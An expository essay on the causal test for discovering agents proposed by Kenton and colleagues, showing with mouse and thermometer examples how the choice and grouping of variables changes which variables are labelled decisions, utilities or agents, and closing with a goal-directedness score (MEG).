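# How the choice of variables changes what causal tests identify as an agent

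## How the causal test for agents works

In economics, philosophy and artificial intelligence, an agent is something that acts to bring about an outcome, such as a shopper, a firm or an animal looking for food. In textbook models, the agents are specified at the outset, but elsewhere someone has to find them, and it is not always clear what they are. People choose deliberately in some settings but let other people use them like tools in others. A machine-learning system can have several parts, none an agent alone, that engineers train at different times and towards different goals. People who work on AI safety want to find the agents in such systems because a system that competently pursues a goal may keep pursuing it in circumstances its designers never expected.

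*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for finding agents. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it acts, if its actions had different effects on the world. The test's verdict covers whether a system contains agents, how many there are, what each one chooses and what it chooses it for. A person must first list the variables that describe the system, and two people who list different variables for the same system can get different verdicts.

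### The firm and the rock

A firm sets the price of its product to make as much profit as it can. If its customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably charge a different price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as if someone had picked it for the job, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would still be the same size. The firm's price and the rock's size are both optimal for some result, but only the price is what it is because of the result it produces.

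The causal test goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues take this to mean that a system moved by reasons would act differently if it knew that the world worked differently. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Kenton's, likewise equates agency with goal-directedness, meaning acting as if trying to push the world in a particular direction.

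Earlier formal definitions looked at what a system actually does. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed that a system is an agent if stating a goal describes its behaviour more briefly than listing what it does. Kenton and colleagues object that a system making a single yes-or-no choice already has a description too short to compress, and that the rock may count as an agent because "it minimises the flow" fits its behaviour perfectly. Asking what the system would do if the pipe were wider avoids both problems but requires an experiment, or at least a well-defined thought experiment, while the older definition needed only a record of behaviour.

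### Variables, arrows and interventions

A causal model is built from variables, which can take different values, such as a price, whether a pipe is blocked, or where a mouse is standing. In a structural causal model, the kind Kenton and colleagues use, each variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of its causes and some random noise. The causal graph has an arrow from W to V when V's equation depends on W, in which case W is a parent of V and V is a child of W.

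In an intervention, the experimenter overrides a variable's equation by setting its value by hand, then watches what happens to the other variables. This is different from noticing that two things tend to go together. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2024) use "seeing" for questions such as what a symptom reveals about a disease, and "doing" for questions such as whether an aspirin will cure a headache. In a soft intervention, the experimenter changes how a variable depends on its causes without removing the dependence.

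The running example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's new position, X, matches its choice only with probability p = 0.75. The rest of the time it slides to the opposite side. Cheese lies in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The graph is a chain, D → X → U.

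If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The first term is the chance that it arrives on the right and the cheese is there, and the second is the chance that it slips to the left and the cheese is there. Going left succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the two probabilities swap and left becomes the better choice. In general, the advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is positive when p and q are on the same side of one half, negative when they are on opposite sides, and zero when either is exactly one half.

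### Rules as variables

The numbers p and q appear in the equations but not in the chain D → X → U. Treating them as variables too makes the test possible.

Kenton and colleagues therefore use two layers, an approach they adapted from Lewis Hammond and colleagues' work on causal games. The object-level variables are the quantities in the situation, here D, X and U. Each has exactly one mechanism variable, the rule that determines how it depends on its object-level parents. The mechanism of X is the slip rule, set by p, and the mechanism of U is the cheese rule, set by q. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule, such as "go right". A mechanised causal graph shows both layers and any influences that mechanisms have on one another.

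Suppose the experimenter puts the mouse in the same three squares again and again, and the mouse learns only from earlier trials. An object-level intervention happens in one trial, after the learning has settled. For example, the experimenter might pick the mouse up and set it down on the left. The mouse could not have anticipated this, so its rule stays the same. A mechanism intervention changes a rule across all trials, for instance by putting the cheese mostly on the left from now on, and the mouse has the chance to adapt. To measure a mechanism, the experimenter watches many trials after the behaviour has stopped changing. An exact measurement would take infinitely many.

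If the cheese rule changes, the mouse's decision rule will, given time, change too, so there is an arrow from the first mechanism to the second. Much work in causal modelling assumes that there are no arrows between mechanisms, which is sensible for physical laws. Countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in all of them.

This influence runs against the order of events within a trial, since the mouse chooses first and then finds the cheese or doesn't. The influence is possible because the mouse has learned from earlier trials where the cheese tends to be. Kenton and colleagues note that this matches Scott Garrabrant's definition of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future.

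### Algorithm 1: finding the arrows

The test consists of two procedures. Algorithm 1 takes the results of interventions and produces a mechanised causal graph. Algorithm 2 reads the agents off that graph. The figures that both need for the mouse are these:

| What the experimenter sets | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
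| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| Mouse lands on the right 75% of the time whatever it chooses, q = 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | neither |
| Mouse lands on the right 75% of the time whatever it chooses, q = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | neither |
| Cheese turns up half the time wherever the mouse is, p = 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |
| Cheese turns up half the time wherever the mouse is, p = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | neither |

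Algorithm 1 begins with a procedure that Kenton and colleagues call leave-one-out discovery. To test whether W directly influences V, the experimenter intervenes to fix every variable except V, then changes only W. If the distribution of V shifts under any setting of the other variables, there is an arrow from W to V. The mouse model has six variables, three at the object level and three mechanisms, so there are thirty ordered pairs to test.

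Changing the choice D from right to left lowers the chance that the mouse ends up on the right from 0.75 to 0.25, so there is an arrow from D to the mouse's position X. There is no arrow from D to U because, with the position held fixed, the choice makes no difference to whether the mouse finds the cheese. If the position could vary, the choice would affect the cheese and a false direct arrow would appear. Each mechanism also has an arrow to its own object-level variable.

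The arrows that matter most for agency are those into the decision rule. When p stays at 0.75 and q changes from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse's rule changes from right to left, as the first two rows of the table show, so there is an arrow from the cheese rule to the decision rule. When q stays at 0.9 and p changes from 0.75 to 0.25, the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way and the rule also changes, so there is an arrow from the slip rule to the decision rule. There is no arrow from the decision rule to either of the others, because training the mouse always to go left doesn't alter the ice or move the cheese.

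Under some settings the mouse will not respond. At p = 0.5, for example, it lands on a random square whatever it does, so information about the cheese does not help it. The algorithm therefore tries other settings, and finding one in which the mouse responds is enough. The test also fixes everything else, including the mouse's position. A mouse that could not affect its position would have no reason to adapt, but the experimenter fixes the position at the object level, inside single trials and after the decision rule has settled, so the mouse still learns as if its choice mattered.

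### Terminal edges

The mouse adapts to both the slip rule and the cheese rule, so the steps so far don't distinguish them. But the mouse cares about the cheese for its own sake, and about where it stands only because of the cheese. The second half of Algorithm 1 identifies the influences that come from what the mouse values for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues call these influences terminal edges.

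The test uses a mechanism intervention that makes a variable ignore its object-level parents, which amounts to cutting the arrows into that variable. Because the cut happens at the mechanism level, the agent, if there is one, can find out about it. An influence of W's mechanism on V's mechanism is a terminal edge if it persists when the experimenter cuts W off from its children but disappears when the experimenter cuts V off from its children.

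The edge from the cheese rule to the decision rule is terminal because it passes both parts of the test. First, the influence must survive when U is cut off from its children, and it does because U has none. Second, the influence must disappear when the choice is cut off from its only child, the position. The experimenter makes this cut by having the mouse land on the right 75% of the time whatever it chooses. Moving the cheese from mostly right to mostly left still lowers the mouse's chance of getting the cheese from 0.7 to 0.3, but the drop is the same for both choices, so the mouse has no reason to change its rule and the influence disappears.

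X has one child, U, and the experimenter cuts the link between them by making the cheese turn up half the time wherever the mouse is. Both choices now succeed with probability 0.5 however slippery the ice is, so the mouse stops adapting to changes in p and the slip rule no longer influences its choice. This shows that its position mattered to the mouse only as a means of getting the cheese.

In a summary for general readers, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a terminal edge roughly as one that would remain if the first variable had no outgoing arrows. The full definition also requires the edge to disappear when the choice is cut off from everything downstream. As an invented example, suppose the device that places the cheese also drives a lamp, so that resetting the device changes how often the lamp lights. The lamp's mechanism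 responds to the cheese rule, and because U has no children, the response survives cutting U's outgoing arrows. But it also survives when the experimenter stops the lamp's light from affecting anything. The lamp was not lighting for the sake of anything downstream, so the edge is not terminal and the lamp is not a decision.

In a critical commentary on *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov pointed out that the paper's informal version of this check leaves it unclear what V's mechanism is supposed to respond to. He noted that the check makes sense only as formally defined, which requires V's mechanism to stop responding to changes in the mechanisms of variables downstream of V once V's children ignore V.

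### Algorithm 2: from arrows to agents

Algorithm 2 uses the terminal edges between mechanisms to label the variables. If a variable's mechanism is at the start of a terminal edge, the variable is a utility, something an agent tries to increase. If its mechanism is at the end of one, the variable is a decision, something an agent chooses. Every other variable is a chance variable. The algorithm then gives the same colour to all decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, directly or through others, and each colour stands for one agent.

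The mouse example has a single terminal edge, from the cheese rule to the decision rule. So D is a decision, U is a utility, X is a chance variable, and D and U form one agent. The algorithm produces this desired answer without being given in advance which of the three variables belong to the mouse.

There are two agents if the terminal edges form two unconnected clusters, and none if there are no terminal edges. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the second case with a chain in which X causes Y, Y causes Z, and no mechanism responds to any other. A model of the rock's size and the flow of water also has no terminal edges, because changing how the flow depends on the size does not change the rule that fixes the size.

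In a forum discussion of *Discovering Agents*, co-author zac_kenton (2022) guessed that the procedure's running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but added that he had not considered it in great detail. The number of pairs of variables grows at that rate, but for each pair the procedure may also have to run through every combination of settings of the remaining variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Another co-author, Tom Everitt, was not much concerned about practicality. In the discussion that includes Leventov's comments, he wrote that it matters that someone could run the experiment in principle, because this gives claims about agents a definite meaning even when nobody runs it.

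### When the verdict is correct

The test detects a decision if a few modest conditions hold. The model must include what the agent cares about, or a variable on the causal path to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must be able to make interventions that would change the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them. Under these conditions alone, however, the test can also mislabel other variables as decisions.

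To rule out such errors Kenton and colleagues prove a theorem. Suppose there is a true causal game, a model in which the decisions, the utilities and the agents they belong to already have their correct labels. Feed the results of interventions on it to Algorithm 1, pass the resulting graph to Algorithm 2, and the output is the true game's own graph, with the right arrows, labels and grouping. The proof needs five assumptions:

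1. The decisions and utilities of one agent hang together, and those of different agents stay apart. Two variables count as linked here if one is a decision and the other is a utility of the same agent that the decision can influence without going through another of that agent's utilities.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent responds with the best policy available to it, given what the others do.
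3. An agent breaks ties in a fixed order. Between equally good rules it always picks the same one.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that respond to others in the way a terminal edge requires.
5. For every variable, the experimenter can install any deterministic rule relating it to its parents.

The mouse shows how these assumptions work together. The fifth assumption lets the experimenter remove all chance from the ice and the cheese, so that p = 1 and q = 1. The optimal mouse then goes right. When the experimenter reverses the cheese rule to q = 0, the mouse goes left, and this response produces the terminal edge. When the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, choosing left and choosing right do equally well, and the mouse doesn't switch between them because it breaks ties in a fixed order. If it broke ties at random, it could change its choice just as the experimenter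 moved the cheese, and the test would wrongly count the coincidence as a response.

Optimality is a strong requirement. At q = 0.51, going right succeeds with probability 0.505 and going left with probability 0.495. At q = 0.49, these are reversed. An optimal mouse would change its rule between the two, but a real mouse would need an enormous number of trials to notice the difference. In simple cases this matters less than it seems to, because the experimenter can use large changes, to which an imperfect learner will also respond, although the theorem's guarantee covers only a perfect learner.

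Installing any rule one chooses is easy in a computer simulation but harder elsewhere. Leventov argued that a mechanism can be anything the modeller imagines if nobody can intervene on it and it can be seen only through the variable it governs. *Discovering Agents* partly meets this objection, since it requires a fully clear way to measure and intervene on every variable, including mechanisms.

The assumption that only decisions have terminal edges stops the test from labelling a non-decision as a decision. The proof rules out such errors by citing this assumption, so the theorem gives no independent evidence that everything which adapts for a downstream reason should count as deciding. That claim comes from the definition, and the proof gives a reader who doubts the definition no reason to accept it.

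Kenton and colleagues worry most about the requirement that agents be separate, which two of their example games violate. One is the assistance game, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it cannot see and must infer from the human's actions. Both want the same thing, so they share one utility variable. Algorithm 1 produces what Kenton and colleagues consider the correct mechanised graph, but Algorithm 2 assigns all the human's and the robot's decisions to a single agent. In the other game, Ann's choice affects Bob's payoff and Bob's choice affects Ann's. Ann can influence her own payoff only because Bob adapts his rule to hers. The test classifies both her choice and her payoff as chance variables, so it fails to identify her as an agent. Kenton and colleagues leave the repair of both cases to later work. They keep the assumption because if some of an agent's decisions had nothing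 to do with the rest, no experiment could tell whether they belonged to someone else.

### The theorem takes the variables as given

The theorem compares the true game's graph with the graph the test produces, and both use the variables already chosen for the true game. If those variables are D, X and U, the test will label them correctly under the five assumptions, but the theorem does not address whether they were the right variables to use. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the abstract of the paper's journal version, which says that the method discovers agents from data "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

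Kenton and colleagues give advice on choosing the list of variables, but no procedure. Variables should stand for things the modeller is concerned with, either as means by which an agent could exert influence or as things of value in themselves. The possible values of a variable should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. This advice rules out some bad lists but leaves many acceptable ones. Kenton and colleagues concede that the labels "decision" and "utility" hold only relative to the list, which they describe as a frame for modelling the system.

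The test also requires the variables to be divided into objects and mechanisms. Ryan Carey, replying to zac_kenton's post, observed that the definition works well once someone has divided them neatly, but that applying it to a physical system requires knowing beforehand what counts as a policy. He doubted that this question has objectively right or wrong answers, and gave the spinal reflex as an example. Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on the division, but thought that a repeated situation supplies a natural one. That seems right for the mouse, which has separate trials, but with a thermostat it is less obvious whose rule is meant.

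The five assumptions also don't determine which list of variables is the true one. Two modellers can study the same system with different variables and each meet all five assumptions. Under the theorem, both of their graphs are then correct, even if they disagree about what the agent is deciding.

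## A thermometer and its blueprint: leaving variables out

Kenton and colleagues give a case of this kind in an appendix to *Discovering Agents*. A designer draws a blueprint (B), a workshop builds a thermometer from it (T), and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not (C). The graph is a chain, B → T → C, the same shape as the mouse's. Three modellers study this process. The first includes all three variables, the second leaves out B, and the third leaves out C. The test gives a different result for each.

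The appendix gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the designer can draw a thermometer marked in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and a reading counts as correct if the thermometer uses the same scale as the public. Under its normal convention, the workshop builds what the blueprint shows 90% of the time. If it adopts a new convention and reads the drawings the other way round, that falls to 10%. The designer wants correct readings and knows both the public's scale and the workshop's convention.

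| Scale the public uses | How often the workshop builds what the blueprint shows | Best blueprint | Share of Celsius thermometers | Correct readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 90% | Celsius | 90% | 90% |
| Fahrenheit | 90% | Fahrenheit | 10% | 90% |
| Celsius | 10% | Fahrenheit | 90% | 90% |
| Fahrenheit | 10% | Celsius | 10% | 90% |

### Three lists, three verdicts

For the first modeller, the mechanism of T is the workshop's convention and the mechanism of C is the public's scale. The designer draws a different blueprint if either one changes, so both influence the designer's rule. The influence of the scale is a terminal edge because C has no children to cut, and the designer would have no reason to respond to the scale if the workshop ignored the blueprint. The influence of the convention is not terminal, because it disappears when half of all readings count as correct whichever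 thermometer the workshop builds. B is therefore the decision, C is the utility and T is a chance variable, as in the mouse example.

The second modeller lists only T and C. When the public switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the share of Celsius thermometers falls from 90% to 10%, so the mechanism of C influences the mechanism of T. To test whether this edge is terminal, the modeller makes half of all readings count as correct regardless of the thermometer, then raises that proportion to nine tenths. Neither setting favours one scale, so the designer draws the same blueprint as before and the share of Celsius thermometers doesn't change. The edge is therefore terminal, which makes T the decision and C the utility.

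Kenton and colleagues consider this verdict reasonable, since someone did decide to produce a particular kind of thermometer to get correct readings. But the verdict doesn't mean that a thermometer is an agent. A finished thermometer keeps its markings whatever the public does. The designer, who no longer appears in the model, changes which kind of thermometer the workshop produces.

The third modeller lists only B and T. If the public uses Celsius and the workshop reverses its convention, the designer switches from Celsius blueprints to Fahrenheit ones. The workshop's influence on the designer passes the first half of the terminal-edge check because T has no children on this list, so there are no links to cut. It also passes the second half, because a designer whose blueprints the workshop ignored would have no reason to adapt them to the workshop. The test therefore identifies B as the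 decision and T as the utility. The first modeller classed the same influence as non-terminal because it disappeared when the link from T to C was cut, but the third modeller's list doesn't include C.

### Why the verdicts do not contradict one another

The first two modellers seem to disagree about a fact. If someone asks them whether the mechanism of T responds when the public changes its scale, the first will answer no and the second yes. Both are right, because they use the same name for different quantities. In the first model the mechanism of T is a rule that takes a blueprint and gives the chances of each kind of thermometer, P(T | B). In the second model there is no blueprint for the rule to start from, and the mechanism of T is the overall distribution of thermometers, P(T). The two are related by

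P(T = t) = Σ_b P(T = t | B = b) × P(B = b).

When the public changes its scale, the designer changes P(B), and P(T) changes with it even though the workshop follows blueprints as before. The table's second column shows the first modeller's mechanism, and the fourth shows the second modeller's. From the first row to the second, the second column stays at 90% while the fourth falls to 10%. From the first row to the third, the second column falls to 10% while the fourth stays at 90%, because the designer compensates for the new convention.

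A modeller gets from the first model to the second by marginalising over B, which means leaving it out and letting the remaining variables absorb its effects. Kenton and colleagues use the same operation to fold the earlier rounds of a repeated game into a single one. Marginalising also changes which experiments the modeller can run. The first modeller intervenes on the mechanism of T by retraining the workshop, while the second dictates which thermometers come out of it. Only the first can hold the designer's rule fixed while changing the scale, as leave-one-out discovery requires. The second model doesn't include that rule, so the designer's response shows up as a response of T.

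The first and third modellers agree on what each mechanism is, and agree that the designer responds to the workshop's convention. They differ only on whether the designer values the thermometer for its own sake. The test for this cuts a variable off from its children on the list, so "for its own sake" can only mean that no listed variable downstream of the thermometer explains the response.

### The relabelling rule

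Kenton and colleagues state the general rule in the discussion section of *Discovering Agents*. If the list of variables leaves out a decision but includes some of its children, the test will label those children as decisions. If the list leaves out a utility but includes some of its parents, the test will label those parents as utilities. A modeller who leaves out the cheese will therefore conclude that the mouse wants to stand on the right, and one who leaves out the mouse's choice will conclude that its position is the decision. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further and treats whether a system is an agent at all as relative, not just the labels.

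The first half of the rule holds only for children through which the decision affects what the agent values, as T does here, and not for side effects. Suppose the designer also files a copy of each blueprint in an archive, where it affects nothing else, and a modeller lists only the archived copy and the correctness of the reading. The copy is a child of the missing decision, and the mix of copies in the archive changes when the public changes its scale. But the copy has no children, so the modeller cannot stop this response by cutting anything. Like the lamp wired to the cheese device, the copy fails the second half of the terminal-edge check, and the test labels it a chance variable.

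### What the designer wants

The third modeller's label means that the designer cares about the kind of thermometer, and the experiments show which kind. In a country that uses Celsius, whenever the workshop changes its convention, the designer changes the blueprint to keep the share of Celsius thermometers at 90%. A modeller who ran the same experiments in a country that uses Fahrenheit would see the designer hold that share at 10%. The two modellers would use the same two variables and get the same labels, but draw opposite conclusions about what the designer wants. Each conclusion predicts the designer's behaviour only while the public keeps its scale. The first modeller's conclusion, that the designer wants correct readings, holds in all four rows of the table.

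Adding variables can change the first modeller's conclusion in the same way. If the designer wanted correct readings only because accurate thermometers sell better, adding sales to the list would turn C into a chance variable and sales into the utility. The modeller couldn't discover this from the results for the shorter list, because C has no children there and so passes the first half of the check automatically. When the test labels a variable as a utility, the modeller can safely conclude only that the system adapts in order to affect that variable, perhaps for the sake of something that isn't on the list.

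Leaving out a utility can also make the test assign an agent a goal it doesn't have. Suppose the public's scale is itself a variable, S, and C records whether T and S match. If the modeller includes B, T, S and C, the test labels S a chance variable, because the designer stops responding to it when C no longer depends on it. If the modeller drops C, S has no children left. The designer still draws a different blueprint when the public's usual scale changes, and stops doing so if the workshop ignores blueprints, so the test labels both T and S as utilities. This follows from the relabelling rule, since both are parents of C. But the designer can't influence which scale the public uses and isn't trying to.

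The labels in this case do not fit the behaviour that produced them. In a causal game, an agent's total utility is the sum of its utility variables. Suppose the designer's total were one score for the thermometer plus another for the public's scale. The choice of blueprint would not affect the second score, so a change of scale would never give the designer a reason to draw a different blueprint. The five assumptions of the correctness theorem can't all hold for a game with these variables and labels, so the theorem does not establish that the verdict is correct.

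In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, a paper about when a group counts as one agent, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) avoid this problem by treating a utility as a function that assigns a number to the values of the variables, rather than as a variable in the graph. They argue for this with an example of two agents, one who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and one who wants as few as possible. If each agent had its own utility variable, the two variables would be linked logically, but the links in a causal graph are supposed to be causal. In the thermometer case, the designer's utility can be a function that equals 1 when T and S match and 0 otherwise. Leaving out C then does no harm, provided that T and S are both included.

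Under their definition, a mechanism variable is an agent with a given utility function if it responds rationally to that function under every setting of the other mechanisms. The claim that the designer wants Celsius thermometers fails this test in the first model, because the designer makes mostly Fahrenheit ones when the public uses Fahrenheit. The claim passes in the third model because the public's scale is not among the mechanisms the modeller can set, so the modeller can't test how the designer responds when it changes.

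But the definition only checks whether a proposed utility function fits the behaviour, and more than one function can fit. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that every variable counts as an agent if its utility function is constant, since any behaviour is then optimal. They relate this to an older result that behaviour does not in general determine the reward. To exclude these cases, they define a non-trivial agent as one whose way of responding to its parents differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The designer meets this condition, but the table would be the same whether the designer's utility for a correct reading were 1 or 100.

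### Whether the agent survives

Each of the three modellers finds exactly one agent. The appendix stops at three lists, but the same procedure gives verdicts for the others that the three variables allow:

| Variables on the list | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| B, T and C | B | C |
| T and C | T | C |
| B and T | B | T |
| B and C | B | C |
| B alone, T alone or C alone | none | none |

Leaving out T, the chance variable, does not change the labels, but it hides how the designer gets correct readings. With only B and C on the list, a change in the workshop's convention and a change in the scale the public uses each lower the chance that a Celsius blueprint leads to a correct reading from 90% to 10%. The modeller can therefore see the designer adapt but cannot tell which change the designer is adapting to.

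The test still finds the agent when any one variable is left out, but not when two are, because a terminal edge needs two mechanisms and a single variable has only one. Someone who recorded only T would see the share of Celsius thermometers fall from 90% to 10% when the public changed its scale, but would have no variable to connect the change to, even though the designer was working exactly as before. Finding no agent with a very short list of variables is therefore weak evidence that a system contains none. A second variable doesn't always help. In the archive case, a modeller who lists the archived copies and the correctness of the readings finds no agent either.

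In the forum discussion of the paper, Kenton suggested that coarse-graining could reduce the number of variables when the test was impractical to run. He expected this to preserve whether there is any agent, but not the number of agents or the labels. He cited the thermometer as an example of the labels changing, and added that he had no results. The thermometer fits his expectation as long as the list keeps two of the three variables. The paper is more cautious, warning that the choice of coarse-graining may affect whether the test discovers agents.

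### How the authors qualified the claim

The abstract that Kenton and colleagues posted in August 2022 presented an algorithm "for discovering agents from empirical data" without stating any conditions, though the body of the paper already gave the limits. The forum post introducing the paper likewise listed the unqualified claim among its headline results and mentioned the dependence on the chosen variables only near the end.

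In the journal version of the abstract, Kenton and colleagues added the conditions that someone supplies the variables and that certain assumptions hold. The condition about variables applies to the thermometer example, where three sets of variables give three correct verdicts. They also replaced "agents" with "the presence of agents", which may be only a change of style, since the algorithms still label decisions and utilities as before. But an agent's presence is the part of the verdict that Kenton expected to be more robust, although in the thermometer example it also depends on the choice of variables.

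## A mouse with two options or four: grouping the values of a choice

A modeller can also coarsen a description by keeping every variable but recording fewer of its values, for instance by noting that the mouse moved but not which way. If a variable has only one value left, this has the same effect as leaving it out, because it can no longer vary. The mouse example can therefore be used to test whether coarse-graining preserves the presence of an agent, as Kenton and colleagues expect. The derivations here are new, and apply Kenton and colleagues' two algorithms to their own example.

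### Merging left and right

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the mouse goes right and lands on the right 75% of the time. Suppose the modeller replaces "left" and "right" with the single value "moves" for the choice D, and leaves the position X and the cheese U unchanged. The choice now has the same value in every trial, so the model has no decision rule that could change. The mechanism of X is now the overall chance of landing on each side, instead of the slip rule. When the experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the mouse starts going left, and the chance that it lands on the right falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The cheese rule therefore influences the mechanism of X.

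This influence is a terminal edge for the same reason as in the thermometer model without the blueprint. U has no children, and the mouse has no reason to change direction once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The test labels X the decision, U the utility and D a chance variable, as the relabelling rule would predict if D were missing. Kenton's expectation holds, since the test still finds one agent and only a label has moved.

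If the modeller also merges the values of X, recording only that the mouse ended up on one of the outer squares, U is the only variable that still varies. The mouse finds the cheese in 70% of trials both before the experimenter moves it and after the mouse has adapted. With only one mechanism that can change, there is no terminal edge, so the test finds no agent, even though the mouse behaves exactly as it did before the merge. Kenton's expectation is therefore false as a general claim about coarse-graining.

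Merging only the values of X leaves D as the decision and U as the utility. The modeller still sees that going right succeeds 70% of the time and going left 30%, and that the mouse switches when the experimenter swaps those probabilities.

### How far the cheese moves

Whether the test finds an agent also depends on which experiments the experimenter can run. Suppose the device that places the cheese can lower q from 0.9 to 0.6 but no further, and nobody can alter the ice. At q = 0.6, going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55, and going left with probability 0.45. Right is still the better choice, so the mouse doesn't change its rule. The experimenter finds no arrow into the decision rule and concludes there is no agent, even with left and right recorded separately. A device that could lower q to 0.4 would reverse the two probabilities, and the mouse would go left.

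Between 0.9 and 0.6, the mouse is as unresponsive as the rock in the pipe. The correctness theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the experimenter can install any deterministic rule, including one that always puts the cheese on the left. For an experimenter who cannot install every such rule, a verdict of "no agent" may only mean that no available experiment gave the agent a reason to act differently.

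A mouse with four options shows how the grouping and the range of experiments interact. Suppose it can walk or creep in either direction. Walking works as before. A creeping mouse lands on the side it chose 95% of the time, but one time in ten the cheese has gone before it arrives. These numbers are invented, and they give the following chances of getting the cheese:

| Chance that the cheese is on the right | Creep right | Walk right | Walk left | Creep left | Best choice |
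|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.13 | creep right |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 | walk right |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.53 | walk left |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.77 | creep left |

One modeller records only the mouse's direction and another only its pace. If the experimenter lowers q from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse switches from creeping right to creeping left, and only the first modeller records a change. Lowering q to 0.6 instead makes the mouse walk right, which only the second modeller records as a change. That experiment revealed nothing about the mouse with two options, so a finer description of the choice can make up for a weaker experiment.

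When grouping the options hides a change in the mouse's choice, the change shows up in how its position X depends on the recorded choice. If the modeller records only pace, the share of creeping trials that end on the right falls from 95% to 5% when q drops to 0.1. If the modeller records only direction, the share of rightward trials that end on the right falls from 95% to 75% when q drops to 0.6. In both cases the test still finds an agent, with X as a decision.

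But suppose a modeller lists only the mouse's pace and whether it gets the cheese, and the experimenter can only switch q between 0.9 and 0.1. The mouse creeps both before and after the switch, and its chance of getting the cheese stays at 77%. The test finds no agent, although both variables still have two values. This is a more realistic counterexample to Kenton's expectation than the mouse that merely "moves", since someone studying caution in mice might well record only pace and success. An experimenter who could install any rule would still find the agent, by giving the mouse the cheese only if it walks, and then only if it creeps.

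### Which groupings are safe

Grouping options doesn't change the test's result if the best choice never switches between options in the same group. Merging left and right fails this condition for the original mouse. Suppose the mouse has three routes to the left, all equally slippery and equally likely to lead to the cheese. However the experimenter changes p or q, the mouse has no reason to switch between these routes, so the modeller can merge them into "left" without changing any label.

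For grouping to leave all the labels unchanged, the best option within each group must stay the same in every experiment, including those that confine the mouse to that group. Such experiments occur because Algorithm 1 holds the grouped choice fixed while it changes the cheese rule. Suppose the modeller records direction, and the experimenter makes the creeping-or-walking mouse go right while the cheese is mostly on the left. The mouse would do better to walk than to creep (0.30 against 0.13), so it would change its pace and the mechanism of X would respond. The test would then label both direction and position as decisions of one agent.

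Modellers can't easily check this in advance, since they would need to know what the mouse wants and how it would respond, which is what the test is supposed to find out. Kinney and Watson's *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) proposes a grouping rule for cases where the goal is already known. Two options go together if both have the highest expected utility, or if neither does. In their example, a person is deciding whether to smoke and which brand. Not smoking has the highest expected utility, so the rule puts all the brands in one group. An earlier method by Chalupka and colleagues groups options only if they have exactly the same effects, so it would keep the brands apart because their effects on the age of death differ slightly.

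When q = 0.9, Kinney and Watson's rule separates the mouse's best option from all the others. If the cheese moves and another option becomes best, the mouse's choice changes group, and the modeller can see the change. When q = 0.5, going left and going right both succeed half the time, so both are best and the rule merges them into "moves". Someone who has to choose while the cheese stays where it is loses nothing by this. But the causal test depends on what the mouse would do if the cheese were somewhere else, and the merged variable doesn't show whether it would switch between left and right. The method of Chalupka and colleagues has a similar problem at p = 0.5, where left and right lead to the same distribution of positions and so count as the same option.

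### A score instead of a verdict

The test gives a yes-or-no answer about each variable, so a small change in the description can turn a decision into a chance variable. A score might change more gradually. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines such a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Both MEG and the causal test draw on Dennett, but MEG starts from his view that ascribing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does.

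To score a mouse for wanting cheese, the modeller first considers every rate of success that the mouse could achieve. For each rate, the modeller finds the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. These maximum entropy policies are predictions of how cheese-seekers of different levels of skill would behave. The score is the amount by which the best of these predictions beats a random guess at what the mouse does:

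MEG_U(π) = max_m E_π [ Σ_D ( log m(D | Pa_D) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, and m ranges over the maximum entropy policies for the utility U. Pa_D, the parents of D, are what the mouse can observe when it chooses, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is an average over what the mouse does. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, in which one bit is 0.69. In their example, the mouse can see which side the cheese is on. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69 (1 bit), and if it does so 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 (0.28 bits).

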